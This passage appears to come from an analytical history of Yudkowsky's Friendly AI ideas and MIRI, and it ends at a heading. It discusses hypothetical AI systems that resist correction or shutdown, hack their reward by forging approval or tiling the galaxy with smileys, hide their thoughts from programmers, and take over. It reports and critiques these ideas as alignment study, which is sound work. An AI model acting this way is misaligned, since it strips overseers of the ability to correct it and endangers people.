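This is a good reply to stories about robots that rebel out of wounded pride, but it helps much less with Minsky's machine, which resents no one. Yudkowsky knew this, and he listed "convergent" subgoals that a machine would adopt under a great many supergoals. They include becoming more capable, preserving its present goals, and turning the solar system into computers if more computing power would help even slightly. So a machine with no survival instinct may still resist being switched off. Yudkowsky didn't consider this a "killer problem" because,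 he argued, a subgoal has no special power to overrule the goal it serves.

### Shoes before socks

A supergoal is something a system values for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it values only as a means to another goal. Most people get into the car to drive to work, and drive to work to earn money. If they lose the job, they stop wanting to get into the car each morning. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a subgoal gets its value from the goal it is predicted to serve, and it gets less value when the prediction is less certain.

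Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mathematician asks a Friendly AI for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that satisfying her is worth 10 points. If a proof has a 90 percent chance of satisfying her, it is worth 9 points. If extra computers would raise the chance of finding the proof by ten percentage points, they are worth 0.9 points. Now suppose that building them would take the whole solar system. This would kill six billion people, and a machine that values people's welfare would count that as a loss vastly greater than 0.9 points. The mathematician would also die, so the proof could not satisfy her and its 9 points would be lost too.

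This is what Yudkowsky meant by a subgoal stomping on a supergoal. He compared it to putting your shoes on before your socks. He saw two ways it could happen. In the first, the machine doesn't look far enough ahead. As an easy safeguard, he suggested that the machine estimate how many grams of matter a plan would affect and think much harder about plans that affect a lot. He also expected any machine clever enough to convert the solar system to be clever enough to notice that this was unfriendly. And if machines were prone to such mistakes, he thought programmers would see plenty of harmless ones in the laboratory first.

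In the second case, a programmer makes the proof itself the machine's supergoal. Nothing else has value to the machine, so it makes no mistake by its own standards if it sacrifices any number of lives to raise the odds of finding the proof by a millionth. Yudkowsky called this "sheer gibbering stupidity" on the programmer's part, but he also noticed that people who worry about controlling AI keep proposing milder forms of it. They want something for a reason, but leave the reason out when they give the machine the order. Norbert Wiener's bottle factory, which had no information about sales, went wrong in this way.

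Yudkowsky's diagnosis is correct for a machine that already has the right supergoal, but Minsky hadn't said that his machine had one. People used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so the proof didn't require a solar system's worth of hardware. That result doesn't show what a far more capable machine would do if the proof were its only goal.

### Treating goals as evidence

Yudkowsky pointed out that if programmers try to write down the right supergoal and fix it in place, the machine will regard its goals as correct by definition and so have a motive to resist improvements to them. Suppose they give it three supergoals and later decide that the third, settling the Riemann hypothesis, was a mistake. If the machine keeps all three goals, it will probably achieve all three things that it now values. If it lets the programmers delete one, it will achieve only two, so it stops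 them.

His remedy was "external reference semantics", in which the machine treats its stated goals as a guess about something outside itself. It pursues friendliness, whatever that turns out to be, and takes what the programmers type as evidence of what friendliness is. If they now say that the Riemann hypothesis matters less than they thought, the machine treats this as a correction to its guess. Stopping them from making such corrections would make it more likely to miss its real goal.

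Yudkowsky worked out how strong this evidence might be. He imagined a machine that starts out 90 percent sure that an action is friendly, such as covering the Moon with computers to work on the hypothesis. He assumed that programmers would object to nine in ten unfriendly actions but only one in ten thousand friendly ones. If they object, the probability that the plan is unfriendly rises from 10 percent to 99.9 percent. If they say nothing, the machine's confidence in the plan rises to about 95 percent, because programmers are more likely to object to bad plans than good ones.

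The figure for silence is a little worrying, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its programmers will wait a long time, by its own standards, to hear from them. Yudkowsky considered this kind of delay in one of his imaginary dialogues. A programmer tells a machine to love its mommy and daddy, and the machine decides to transform the universe into copies of the programmer. When he objects, it agrees at once to revise its goals, but apologises because it has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking. An improved version asks first, reasoning that waiting ten seconds does very little harm if the plan is right and saves the Midwest if the plan is wrong.

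Programmers can't comment on every plan, so the machine also has to learn why they answer as they do. Yudkowsky calls anything that shapes a person's moral conclusions a "shaper", such as a belief in equality or, deeper down, the feeling that treating two people differently requires a reason. Under "shaper semantics", the machine learns these causes as well as the conclusions, so it can correct a conclusion that rests on an error. For example, a programmer might tell the Riemann machine to borrow a hospital's computers overnight because nobody uses them then. If the machine discovers that they monitor patients, it keeps her principle of taking only what others don't need, corrects her false belief, and leaves the computers alone. When people feel that something is wrong but can't fully explain why, the machine marks the judgment as an "anchor" and looks for the missing reasons.

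A machine like this would be more useful than an obedient one, but also harder to stop if it went wrong. It would have to distinguish its makers' mistakes from their considered opinions, and if it confused the two, it would overrule them while believing it was doing what they meant.

The third layer, "causal validity semantics", applies the same treatment to the machine's own construction. Someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" on the screen corrects the q because it came from a slip of the finger, not from her intention. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to examine its own code the same way. If radiation flips a bit and makes the machine value the Riemann hypothesis above everything else, it should trace the new goal to its cause, find that nobody intended it, and remove it. It should also correct mistakes in its basic design. If the programmers came to regret the whole architecture,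 even the part about causal validity, the machine should see their point and rebuild itself as they should have built it.

This relies on the rule that an effect can't be more valid than its cause, which Yudkowsky admitted has no natural stopping point. The machine's goals come from its programmers, who come from evolution, which began with chemicals that had no intentions. Applied all the way back, the rule eliminates every goal, including any reason for applying it. He decided that a rule that eliminates itself doesn't have to eliminate everything else, but said he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

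A more practical difficulty is getting a machine to treat feedback as evidence about its goal, rather than as the goal itself. Yudkowsky warned that in a careless design, the machine's supergoal would become getting whatever signals can adjust that supergoal. The machine would then pursue the words "You have been Friendly" on its keyboard input, and could get them most reliably by typing them itself. He described in great detail how a machine should think to avoid this, but he didn't supply a program that thinks that way.

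### Why not just use Asimov's laws?

The First Law forbids Isaac Asimov's fictional robots to injure people or let them come to harm. The Second requires them to obey orders that don't conflict with the First, and the Third requires them to protect themselves if the first two laws allow it. In one of the stories, the First Law is so deeply embedded that a robot's brain becomes unstable without it. Yudkowsky called this a "pipe dream". He observed that no human language makes it difficult to form an unfriendly sentence, and he didn't expect anyone to build a general intelligence that found it difficult to think unfriendly thoughts.

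A machine that can rewrite itself is even harder to restrain. If a programmer writes a craving for ice cream into its code, the machine will eventually read that line and learn that somebody once thought it should crave ice cream. It can then decide whether that was a good idea, because the line has no authority over it. The same is true of a law the machine doesn't agree with, so the programmers need a second law to protect the first, and a third to protect the second. Yudkowsky called this the Adversarial Swamp.

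Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a self-improving machine to preserve its benevolence the way it would preserve a fast method for sorting lists. If someone replaced the fast method with a slow one, the machine would restore the fast one as soon as it noticed, because speed serves its goals. Similarly, a machine that wanted to be friendly would repair any damage to its friendliness.

Yudkowsky argued that a friendly machine would stay benevolent because it would judge every proposed change by its present goals. Adding an unfriendly goal would probably lead to unfriendly events, which would conflict with those goals, so the machine would reject the change. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children for much the same reason.

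This argument is convincing within its limits, but it applies equally to a machine with bad goals. If Minsky's machine has the proof as its only goal, it will not make itself kinder, because kindness would interfere with the proof. The argument also covers only changes whose effects the machine predicts correctly. Yudkowsky's answer to both problems was to make the machine uncertain about its own goals, a design that the programmers would have to get right before the machine became powerful. He wrote that "you've already lost" if the AI stops wanting to be friendly.

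Yudkowsky did allow a few firm rules, though with the machine's agreement. The most important was that a young AI should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. If it finds a good argument for hiding something, it has probably already gone wrong, so it should distrust the argument. While it is still friendly, it has a reason to accept the rule as a precaution against what it might become. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that had already turned unfriendly might not care about the rule.

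### Can anyone define friendliness?

Yudkowsky did not get to give Minsky his definition at the microphone, and the one he published nine months later is mostly a procedure. His working version was respect for people's volition. The machine should not cause anyone pain, death or alteration against their will, should try to prevent these things, and should try to grant requests. Meanwhile, it would work towards a deeper standard by examining the parts of human nature that practically everyone shares and superimposing all these people's attitudes. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out because each is about a different person, while altruistic ones would add up. He compared this to the difference between ordinary light and a laser. If people still disagreed about something as basic as fairness, the majority would decide.

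Minsky's example is an easy case for this procedure. Yudkowsky guessed that at least 95 percent of people would call it unfriendly to exterminate humanity for the sake of the Riemann hypothesis, and he was surely right that nobody needs a definition to see this. But suppose the machine proposes to use only Mercury, where nobody lives. Some people would approve, others would want the planet left alone, and most have probably never thought about it. The machine would still have to act, but it isn't obvious that these attitudes, laid on top of one another, have a centre.

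Even the working version relies on words that are hard to define. Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* about a society of software minds in which nobody can intervene in a self-aware mind without its consent. A citizen who goes mad may therefore suffer for tens of thousands of subjective years, too damaged to authorise help. Yudkowsky inserted the question "defined how?" beside both "self-aware" and "consent". He regarded such cases as the "fine detail" of friendliness, though they would probably matter a great deal to the mad citizen.

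Minsky had worried since 1984 that people can't state their true desires to a machine. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that they don't have to, because the machine can learn those desires from them. I. J. Good and Wiener offered nothing nearly as specific. But somebody still has to decide whom the machine learns from and which of their reactions count as errors, and those decisions make up much of the definition that Minsky said nobody could give.

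### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also published an alternative to Asimov's laws in 2001. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as an innate emotion that rewards the machine when people are happy and punishes it when they are not. Hibbard wrote that the machine's primary emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans", in a passage that Yudkowsky later quoted back to him.

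Yudkowsky thought that this would destroy the world. In 2006 he circulated a draft of a chapter, published in 2008, that was by then a case for pessimism, and he used Hibbard's proposal in it as an example of a technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence of this kind would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He compared it to a famous story about a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The tank photographs happened to show cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise clouds. (Yudkowsky acknowledged that the story might be apocryphal.)

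In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. He argued that a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy could not be too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He also objected to the comparison with the army's network, because he had proposed reinforcement learning, a framework in which a system learns to do whatever brings it reward and which does not specify what kind of program does the learning.

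Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from putting them in the right category. He gave an example, which Hibbard quoted in his reply of 15 June. During training, a machine sees three smiles labelled as good, and some dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled as bad. Both "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit these labels perfectly. Years later the machine sees a smiley. It can easily tell that this is not a person, but it can't tell from the smiley which rule its makers had in mind. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because it only makes the machine better at pursuing the rule it has learned.

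The programmers also might not discover the problem in time. Yudkowsky wrote that a young machine cannot fill the galaxy with molecular smileys, so nobody has a chance to correct it for doing so. Once it can, its programmers' frowns would count for little against the number of tiny smiles it could produce.

This objection is strong against Hibbard and nearly as strong against Yudkowsky's own reassurances of 2001. Yudkowsky had written then that a machine able to convert the solar system would be smart enough to notice that this was unfriendly, which is close to what Hibbard was now telling him. He had also expected harmless laboratory mistakes to give a warning. In the same email he admitted that he had spent some years measuring a machine's stupidity by how far it strayed from what he was looking for.

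Hibbard had meanwhile revised his proposal in a 2004 paper, replacing the hard-wiring with two sets of learning processes. The first would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. The second would learn how to behave, and would be rewarded for the happiness that the first recognised. Hibbard argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn that a molecular smiley isn't a human being, because people agree on this almost unanimously. He also wanted the machine to give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and to count dead people as maximally unhappy so that it would have no motive to kill miserable people. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper, though he saw no chance of that.

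Yudkowsky didn't think that the revision helped. The machine might now fill the galaxy with tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard was right that the smiley is a caricature and that Yudkowsky had not proved that every system trained by reward must fail. Today's language models can explain the difference between a smiley and a happy person. But a machine can understand the difference and still pursue the reward. If its goal is people's agreement, and it later finds an easier way to get that agreement than pleasing them, it has every reason to use that method.

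Yudkowsky's external reference semantics would avoid this in theory. A machine that treats approval as evidence learns nothing from approval it has forged, just as a detective learns nothing from fingerprints he planted himself. In 2006, neither man could say how to train a machine to treat approval as evidence rather than as the goal.

### What we would want if we knew more

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a new goal for Friendly AI, which he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition. He described it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up together for longer. The first superintelligence would study human nature, work out what humanity would want under those conditions, and be guided by this wherever people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

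In the smiles example from the dispute with Hibbard, the machine had to infer which rule the programmer used to label the pictures. But the programmer might have labelled them differently if he had known more or thought faster, and Yudkowsky told Hibbard that this line of reasoning leads to Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The 2001 design already let the machine correct its programmers' factual errors, but the new proposal makes the wishes of an improved humanity the target from the start and replaces the majority vote with a search for agreement.

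In Minsky's example, the mathematician wants a proof. If she had thought a little longer, she would have added that she wants to be alive to read it. In the Mercury example, people who knew all the facts and had argued about them for centuries might agree on what to do with the planet, and the machine could go ahead. If they still disagreed, the machine would have no common wish to act on and would presumably leave Mercury alone. That seems better than letting 51 percent of humanity decide, though doing nothing is a poor default for questions where people die because of delay.

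Minsky could have asked for another definition here, because there are many ways to make a person wiser and they may produce different results. Someone who reads the philosophers in one order may end up with different convictions from someone who reads them in another. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to extrapolate our wishes in the way that we would wish, but it would need to know some of those wishes before it could start. The result would also be hard to check. If the machine reported that our wiser selves would want something that now repels us, we would not be wise enough to tell whether it was right.

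Coherent Extrapolated Volition also describes a goal without explaining how to make a machine pursue it. A machine can learn the wrong rule for what humanity would want, just as it can learn the wrong rule from pictures of smiles.

By June 2006 Yudkowsky had given up the 2001 design. He told Hibbard that people were entitled to quote it as "a legitimate example of what not to do", but that he would be offended if anyone implied it was still his approach, because he had moved on to "different approaches and higher standards". Hibbard was sure Yudkowsky hadn't rejected all of it. Yudkowsky answered, in a message Hibbard also quoted, that offhand he could think of no positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information. He added that some of its criticisms of other people's methods still held, because it is far easier to say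 what is wrong than what is right.

Yudkowsky didn't go through the reasons in these emails, but his complaint about Hibbard suggests one. He wrote that if a proposal specifies no algorithm, its author can answer every objection by saying his algorithm won't have that problem. *Creating Friendly AI* had the same weakness, since it described at length how a friendly mind would reason but left the programming for later. By Hibbard's account, Yudkowsky now wanted to prove that a machine would never violate certain conditions. Hibbard didn't think anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly forever, and was willing to settle for "more likely".

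## Why did the founder of the movement go from hastening AI to fearing it?

Yudkowsky held a more hopeful view before he adopted the Friendly AI design that he disowned in 2006. In the late 1990s he assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it, so he saw no need to design benevolence into a machine. He thought people only had to build such a mind, and that they should do it quickly.

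Yudkowsky's hurry began with a library book, in which he read Vernor Vinge's sentence about the world passing beyond our understanding. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he used *Sites* (1996) to announce a web page that offered reaching the Singularity as fast as possible as an "Interim Meaning Of Life".

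### Why a clever machine would be a good one

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructed his argument of 1997, warning that he didn't trust his memory of it. It went roughly like this:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or all outcomes are equally worthless.
2. If they are all equally worthless, no choice is better than any other, so this case drops out of the calculation.
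3. If life has a meaning, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, and a superintelligence could.
4. Building a superintelligence is therefore right, if anything is.

When people objected that the machine might kill everybody, the founder at first argued that it would do so only if killing everybody was right or if nothing was right. If nothing was right, building the machine wouldn't be wrong.

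This reasoning fails because it assigns zero value to the case where life has no meaning that any mind could discover. Even if no fact about right and wrong can move every possible mind, people still care whether they live, and a machine with no reason to share that concern may kill them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that life does have such a meaning, and that the machine would then be worth 100 points. If the other 90 percent counts as zero, the plan is worth 10 points. If it counts as minus 100 because the machine kills people, the plan is worth minus 80. Yudkowsky later said that he had confused an argument that would compel any mind with what people mean by the word "right".

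His messages from the time support this reconstruction. In February 1997 Yudkowsky wrote that there was hope for the meaning of life, but that engineering an objective, self-justifying goal would require solving the origin of existence and the problem of consciousness. In another early text, he asked whether an AI that started with no goals could reason its way to some, and answered "Yes". *Real meaning of life has been found* quotes that passage. It was written by an admirer who still agrees with the young Yudkowsky and thinks he changed his mind for irrational reasons.

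In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building AI by 2010, or preferably 2005. He considered nanotechnology the invention most likely to wipe out humanity and AI the best way to survive it, so he wanted AI to come first. Volunteers would write the core program in the open, as they had written Linux. Companies would sell it as a cheap assistant for programmers, since he thought a machine mind would be naturally suited to working with source code. Eventually, a version that could improve itself would run on rented supercomputers. If governments tried to regulate AI, the movement should oppose or evade the rules, and might have to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. The plan was a clear example of what worried Bill Joy, whose essay appeared a few months later.

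When the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky dropped the plan for an open project because he now thought a small private team could do the job. The institute told its supporters that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity, according to Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The word "Friendly" in the institute's first official mission came from a doubt Yudkowsky first had that year.

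### A scruple about a donor

The doubt was that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky described how he nearly dismissed it. He reasoned that if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people who preferred to live would have a motive to support a rival project that respected that preference. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, would presumably rather live, and Yudkowsky didn't want him to regret his generosity.

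So he began designing a fallback morality, in case pure logic supplied none. He thought of it as a small repair to an otherwise perfect theory. But to write the fallback he had to work out how to give a program a goal, which he had never needed to do while he expected the machine to find its own goals. This work grew into Friendly AI. He later thought that his reasons for starting hardly mattered, and that his thinking improved because he had finally begun to work on the details.

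Yudkowsky didn't slow down after he published the design. Well over a year later, on 1 October 2002, he was still announcing pages with titles such as "Why Work Toward the Singularity" and "Why Small Donations Matter" (Yudkowsky, 2002, *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*).

### "Nature was allowed to kill me"

By his own account, Yudkowsky stopped hastening AI within about three months. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that in late 2002 he realized his 1997 proposals would have killed everyone if anyone had managed to build them. The date depends on his memory, but by December 2004 he was telling the SL4 mailing list how mistaken he had once been about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

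He credited the change to an insight about optimization, by which he meant steering the world into a small set of outcomes out of a vast number of possibilities. Intelligence makes a machine better at reaching its goal but doesn't determine what the goal is. Suppose, again for illustration, that a future worth living in has to meet twenty conditions, and that a goal chosen without regard to people would meet each of them half the time. The chance of meeting all twenty is about one in a million. The argument is strong against his earlier belief that a machine's goals would turn out well on their own. It is weaker against an engineer who is at least aiming for a good future, since the outcome then depends on how bad a near miss would be.

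He also came to see that his old arguments for taking the risk, such as the danger from nanotechnology and the carelessness of rival projects, did not excuse it. He was "not being graded on a curve". A project with a 5 percent chance of producing a safe machine would probably kill everyone, even if it was the best in the world and a careless rival had only a 1 percent chance. He compared a gap in one's understanding to ground that may hide a landmine, which goes off however good the reasons for stepping there. He still thought a best guess could guide further thinking, but he no longer thought anyone should rely on one to build a superintelligence.

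He therefore had to say that he wasn't ready to write code. He found this hard because AI researchers respected people who had programs, or at least a company that would write some once it had funding. Some comments on his 2008 essay reflected this attitude. One commenter jokingly asked for the code, and another seriously compared him to someone who spends his life planning the Great American Novel without writing any of it.

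Shane Legg, an AI researcher from New Zealand, made a better objection in the same comments. He expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there was no point in getting to a bad outcome sooner. Both were right, and the choice depends on the odds. A careful project that has a 50 percent chance of being safe but finishes first only one time in ten produces a safe machine 5 percent of the time, the same as a hasty project that always finishes first and has a 5 percent chance of being safe. If somebody could slow down everyone else, the careful project would be far better, but in 2008 neither Legg nor Yudkowsky was proposing that.

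### The mature case

"Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (Yudkowsky 2006, published in 2008), the chapter that attacked Hibbard's proposal, also contains Yudkowsky's mature case for fearing AI. He asked people to redirect any links from *Creating Friendly AI* to this chapter. He thought the greatest danger of AI was that people "conclude too early that they understand it", since few people would knowingly push a button that destroys the world, but many might push one they believed did something else.

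This false confidence comes partly from the habit of imagining other minds as human. Yudkowsky's favourite example was the cover of an old science-fiction magazine, on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist never asked why an insect would find her attractive. People keep the habit even when they know better. In an experiment by Barrett and Keil that he cited, people read stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, and still pictured it in some ways as a person. He thought two AI designs might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia.

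He also described what he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake as large as a city, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them, because the machine would also have to want to bake them. He argued that people who say AI will exterminate us and people who say it will cure our diseases both leave out the motive. But a machine could harm us without having a motive to harm us in particular. It might rearrange the solar system for some other purpose, and, he wrote, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

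To argue for a sudden takeoff, he compared AI to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. If each fission triggers slightly fewer than one further fission on average, the reaction dies out, and if it triggers slightly more than one, the reaction grows. Likewise, if each improvement to an AI leads to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in all before the process ends, but if each leads to 1.0006, the process can continue indefinitely. So a jump in ability might follow years of slow progress without any great new discovery. The comparison shows that such a jump is possible but not that it is likely, because nobody had measured the corresponding number for AI.

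Yudkowsky concluded from this that researchers must solve friendliness before AI arrives. He expected faster computers to make that harder by letting people build AI with less understanding of what they were building. He worried that researchers would accumulate working algorithms without knowing how the whole system worked. He also thought money wouldn't help much yet, because if the Gates Foundation offered $100 million for Friendly AI, he expected a thousand scientists to rewrite their grant proposals and produce "anti-science".

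In the conclusion, Yudkowsky returned to nature's indifference. A tenth-century peasant with tuberculosis died of a problem that was far too hard for him, and humanity could also die of a problem it couldn't solve. He pointed out that even a person who never aged would have to keep the annual risk of death below about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of living a million years. He thought only minds wiser than ours could keep a civilisation that safe, so refusing to build them would not remove the danger. He still believed that "mere fallible humans" could succeed at Friendly AI.

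### Building a 747

If people need wiser minds, improving human ones might seem safer than building AI, since a kind person already has the values that Yudkowsky was trying to put into a machine. In December 2002 he wrote that he would gladly give his ideas for human enhancement to anyone with at least $100 million a year and a way past the US drug regulators. Nobody had offered by then, and computers were still getting faster.

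In the chapter, he gave technical reasons not to wait for cleverer people. Scanning a brain into a computer and making it cleverer would take more computing power, and probably more understanding of the mind, than building an AI. He compared it to enlarging a living bird to the size of a 747 when building the aeroplane would be easier. The brain also evolved to work within narrow limits, and someone enhanced far beyond them might go mad. If enhancing people took longer than building AI, anyone who had waited for it would have lost the time to prepare.

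This is a reasonable case against relying on enhancement, though it doesn't show that a small institute could do any better with AI. He admitted that he wasn't very confident and said he might switch jobs if someone found a good technique. By 2023 he had concluded that nobody would learn to align AI within a few years, and he told an interviewer that he hoped for human intelligence enhancement.

### From formal tools to an emergency

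The Singularity Institute's aims changed along with Yudkowsky's. It was founded to bring about the Singularity, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives its purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute's 2011 plan called for researchers to work on open problems in Friendly AI theory. In December 2012 it sold its name and its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the following month it became MIRI.

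MIRI's mission was now to develop "formal tools for the clean design and analysis" of AI systems, as quoted in EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. *Corrigibility*, a typical 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, asks how to design a machine that lets its programmers shut it down. Suppose the machine expects 10 points for finishing its task and none if it is shut down. It then has a reason to disable its shutdown switch. If the programmers promise it 11 points for a shutdown, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If they make the two rewards equal, it has no preference between the outcomes, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to give one to any machine it builds. The researchers found no proposal that met all their requirements.

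MIRI had money for this work, including more than $14.7 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy by July 2022. But at the end of 2020, MIRI reported that its main line of research since 2017, much of which it had kept secret, had largely failed.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity would not solve the problem and should try to die with more dignity, which he proposed to measure by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Each doubling of those odds, such as from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, would earn one unit. The measure gave people a reason to keep working when success was unlikely. He also meant it to discourage desperate schemes that make sense only if one assumes a lucky break. Because of the date, readers could take the post as a joke if they preferred, but two months later he published a long, serious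 list of reasons to expect disaster.

In March 2023 he wrote in *Time* that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die" (quoted in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*). MIRI shifted its main effort to policy and public communication that year, and in January 2024 it called for an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people.

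Yudkowsky and Soares, who was by then MIRI's president, made the full case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has four main steps:

1. Engineers don't write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read from the numbers what it will pursue.
2. It therefore acquires goals related to its training but not the intended ones. Evolution gave people a taste for food rich in energy, and people invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost none.
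3. A superintelligence with such goals would have little use for people, would want the resources they depend on, and would win any conflict with them.
4. Engineers can correct mistakes only while the machine is too weak to resist, but they can't find out whether the corrections will hold until it is strong. They get one attempt.

Yudkowsky had already made most of the last three steps in his 2008 chapter. The first step was a possibility he feared then, and it had since become the way everyone builds AI.

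The remedy in the book contradicts the chapter. He had written that halting a technology usually requires unanimous agreement, which is impossible to get, and that controls on computers would achieve little because people already wore the raw materials for AI in their wristwatches. In the book, he and Soares want governments to monitor advanced chips and forbid anyone to gather more than a handful without supervision. He had a good reason to change his mind, because the leading systems now need enormous data centres full of chips that few companies can make. But by his own earlier reasoning, people will need less hardware as they learn more about AI, so the permitted number of chips would have to keep falling.

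MIRI now states that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", that the default outcome is human extinction, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. This position is close to Joy's relinquishment, which MIRI's founder dismissed as unworkable in 2001.

### Evidence or argument?

Yudkowsky changed his views in 2000 and 2002 without experimental evidence, since there was no machine to observe. He could discover that his 1997 argument was invalid just by thinking about it. But arguments made without experiments are much better at showing that a disaster is possible than at showing how likely it is.

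*Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that most doom scenarios depend on a series of assumptions, whose probabilities multiply. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make this more precise by listing four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful AI did arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Extinction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the others have failed, the chance of extinction is about 6 percent. To be 95 percent sure of extinction, one must give each an almost 99 percent chance of failing. Yudkowsky and Soares have reasons to doubt each of the four, but their confidence is justified only if all of those reasons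 are very good.

In 2008, a commenter called Cormac asked Yudkowsky how far his "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking. Cormac added that Yudkowsky still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure. The question is fair, because Yudkowsky was sure in 1997 that superintelligence would be good and is nearly sure now that it would be fatal, which shows that he can be confident and wrong. His supporters can answer that he found the mistake himself, and that he made it by trusting an argument because it allowed him to go ahead.

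His loss of hope after 2016 had more to do with events. AI advanced quickly, its builders didn't understand how it worked, companies competed to build it, and MIRI's own research failed. These events support the view that MIRI was losing the race between capability and safety. Other events fit the chapter less well. Yudkowsky had thought AI would most likely advance in sudden jumps and warned people not to count on much notice before it arrived, but AI has improved in public for years, and hundreds of millions of people have tried it. He can reply that the dangerous jump is still ahead. But if slow progress doesn't count against his view and fast progress counts for it, his critics may reasonably ask what would have made him more hopeful.

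### Did the movement start the race?

Some critics accept the warning and blame the movement for making it come true. Their best evidence is how two companies began. Legg, who in 2008 had told Yudkowsky that the cautious would come second, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The founders met Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute, through its Singularity Summit, and he became one of their first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI the next year, partly because they didn't trust Google to control advanced AI alone.

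In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done "more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wanted companies like Altman's to stop, so Altman may have enjoyed saying this, but he was in a position to know about OpenAI's founding.

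The movement's defenders can point out that it did not draw Legg into AI. He had worked for Ben Goertzel's AI company around 2000 and had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. The method that made both companies successful, training large neural networks on fast chips, came mostly from university researchers with no ties to the Singularity Institute. Google had the money and staff to pursue it anyway. So the movement probably brought AI forward somewhat, by giving DeepMind an early investor and OpenAI a motive, but nobody can say whether by months or years.

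The charge is stronger as an explanation of why rival laboratories raced each other. OpenAI's founders reasoned, much as Yudkowsky had in *The Plan to Singularity*, that somebody was going to build something dangerous, so more responsible people should get there first. Yudkowsky had abandoned that reasoning by the end of 2002, when he decided that even the best available project could kill everyone. Legg read the essay in which Yudkowsky explained this and commented beneath it that the cautious project would lose.

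## Why did others who expected superintelligence remain optimistic?

In 2010 DeepMind's Shane Legg sat on a panel with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel at the Singularity Institute's annual Summit. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligent machine would probably kill everyone unless its builders had first worked out how to make it friendly. Goertzel was trying to build one, and thought that Yudkowsky and his circle had never justified their fear.

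The institute had started the Summit in 2006 with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, and the event regularly attracted more than 800 people. The programmes in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* show how widely the speakers differed. In 2006 Nick Bostrom spoke about existential risks, while Max More asked whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom". In 2007 Yudkowsky explained "The Challenge of Friendly AI", and Goertzel gave a talk called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson described a society of emulated minds, or software copies of human brains.

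Kurzweil put his hope in people merging with the machines, Hans Moravec didn't mind if machines replaced us, and others doubted that superintelligence was near. Hanson, Goertzel and the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky gave different reasons for hope. They took superintelligence seriously and wanted people to survive it, but each disputed particular steps in the institute's reasoning.

### Would one project pull ahead?

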